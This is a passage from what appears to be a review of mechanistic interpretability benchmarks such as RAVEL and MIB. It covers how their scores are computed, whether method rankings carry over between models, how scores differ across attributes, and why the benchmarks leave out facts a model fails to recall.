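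This measure checks only the grouping, so a correct group with a wrong description still gets a full score. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look alike, even if they do different things. The low scores of the published groupings suggest that the human answer key is only a rough description of these models.

Other evaluations still rely on published results. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had human experts and Claude Opus 5 judge how reliably their agent reproduced 16 existing papers, and reported that it did better than Claude Code. To separate research skill from memory of published results, a test would need findings published after the underlying model was trained, or models with mechanisms the testers built in. None of the six circuits in the study by Haklay and colleagues involves recalling a fact about a named subject, so it is unknown how well such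 agents would explain that kind of recall.

### New models and new kinds of fact

Rankings of methods have carried over between models in some cases. DAS beat SAEs and neuron masks on RAVEL in Llama 2 7B in 2024, and again in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in MIB, so it is a reasonable method to try first on facts about cities in another model of this size. The path method's results in GPT-2 small and Qwen suggest that rankings of circuit methods may not carry over. Huang and colleagues recommend rebuilding RAVEL for each new model, which requires checking which facts the model knows and repeating the swaps. No model in these benchmarks has more than 8 billion parameters.

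Scores carry over to other attributes less well than the rankings of methods do. A score of 84 percent for continents is a poor guide to the score for employers or dates of death. The data has only six continents, and many cities share each one, so a method can learn a direction for "Asia" from hundreds of examples, whereas few people share a birth date. On laureates who were not in their training data, RAVEL's own probes were 93 percent accurate for gender and 1 percent accurate for year of birth.

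These benchmarks also exclude the facts that a model fails to recall. The RAVEL test on Llama 2 uses entities and prompts that the model answers well, and MIB reports only combinations of task and model with at least 75 percent accuracy. This makes sense for studying how recall works, because an intervention can't change a correct answer that the model never gives. But a method's score then comes almost entirely from successful recall. None of these benchmarks tests whether the same method could find a fact that GPT-5 has stored but can't produce.
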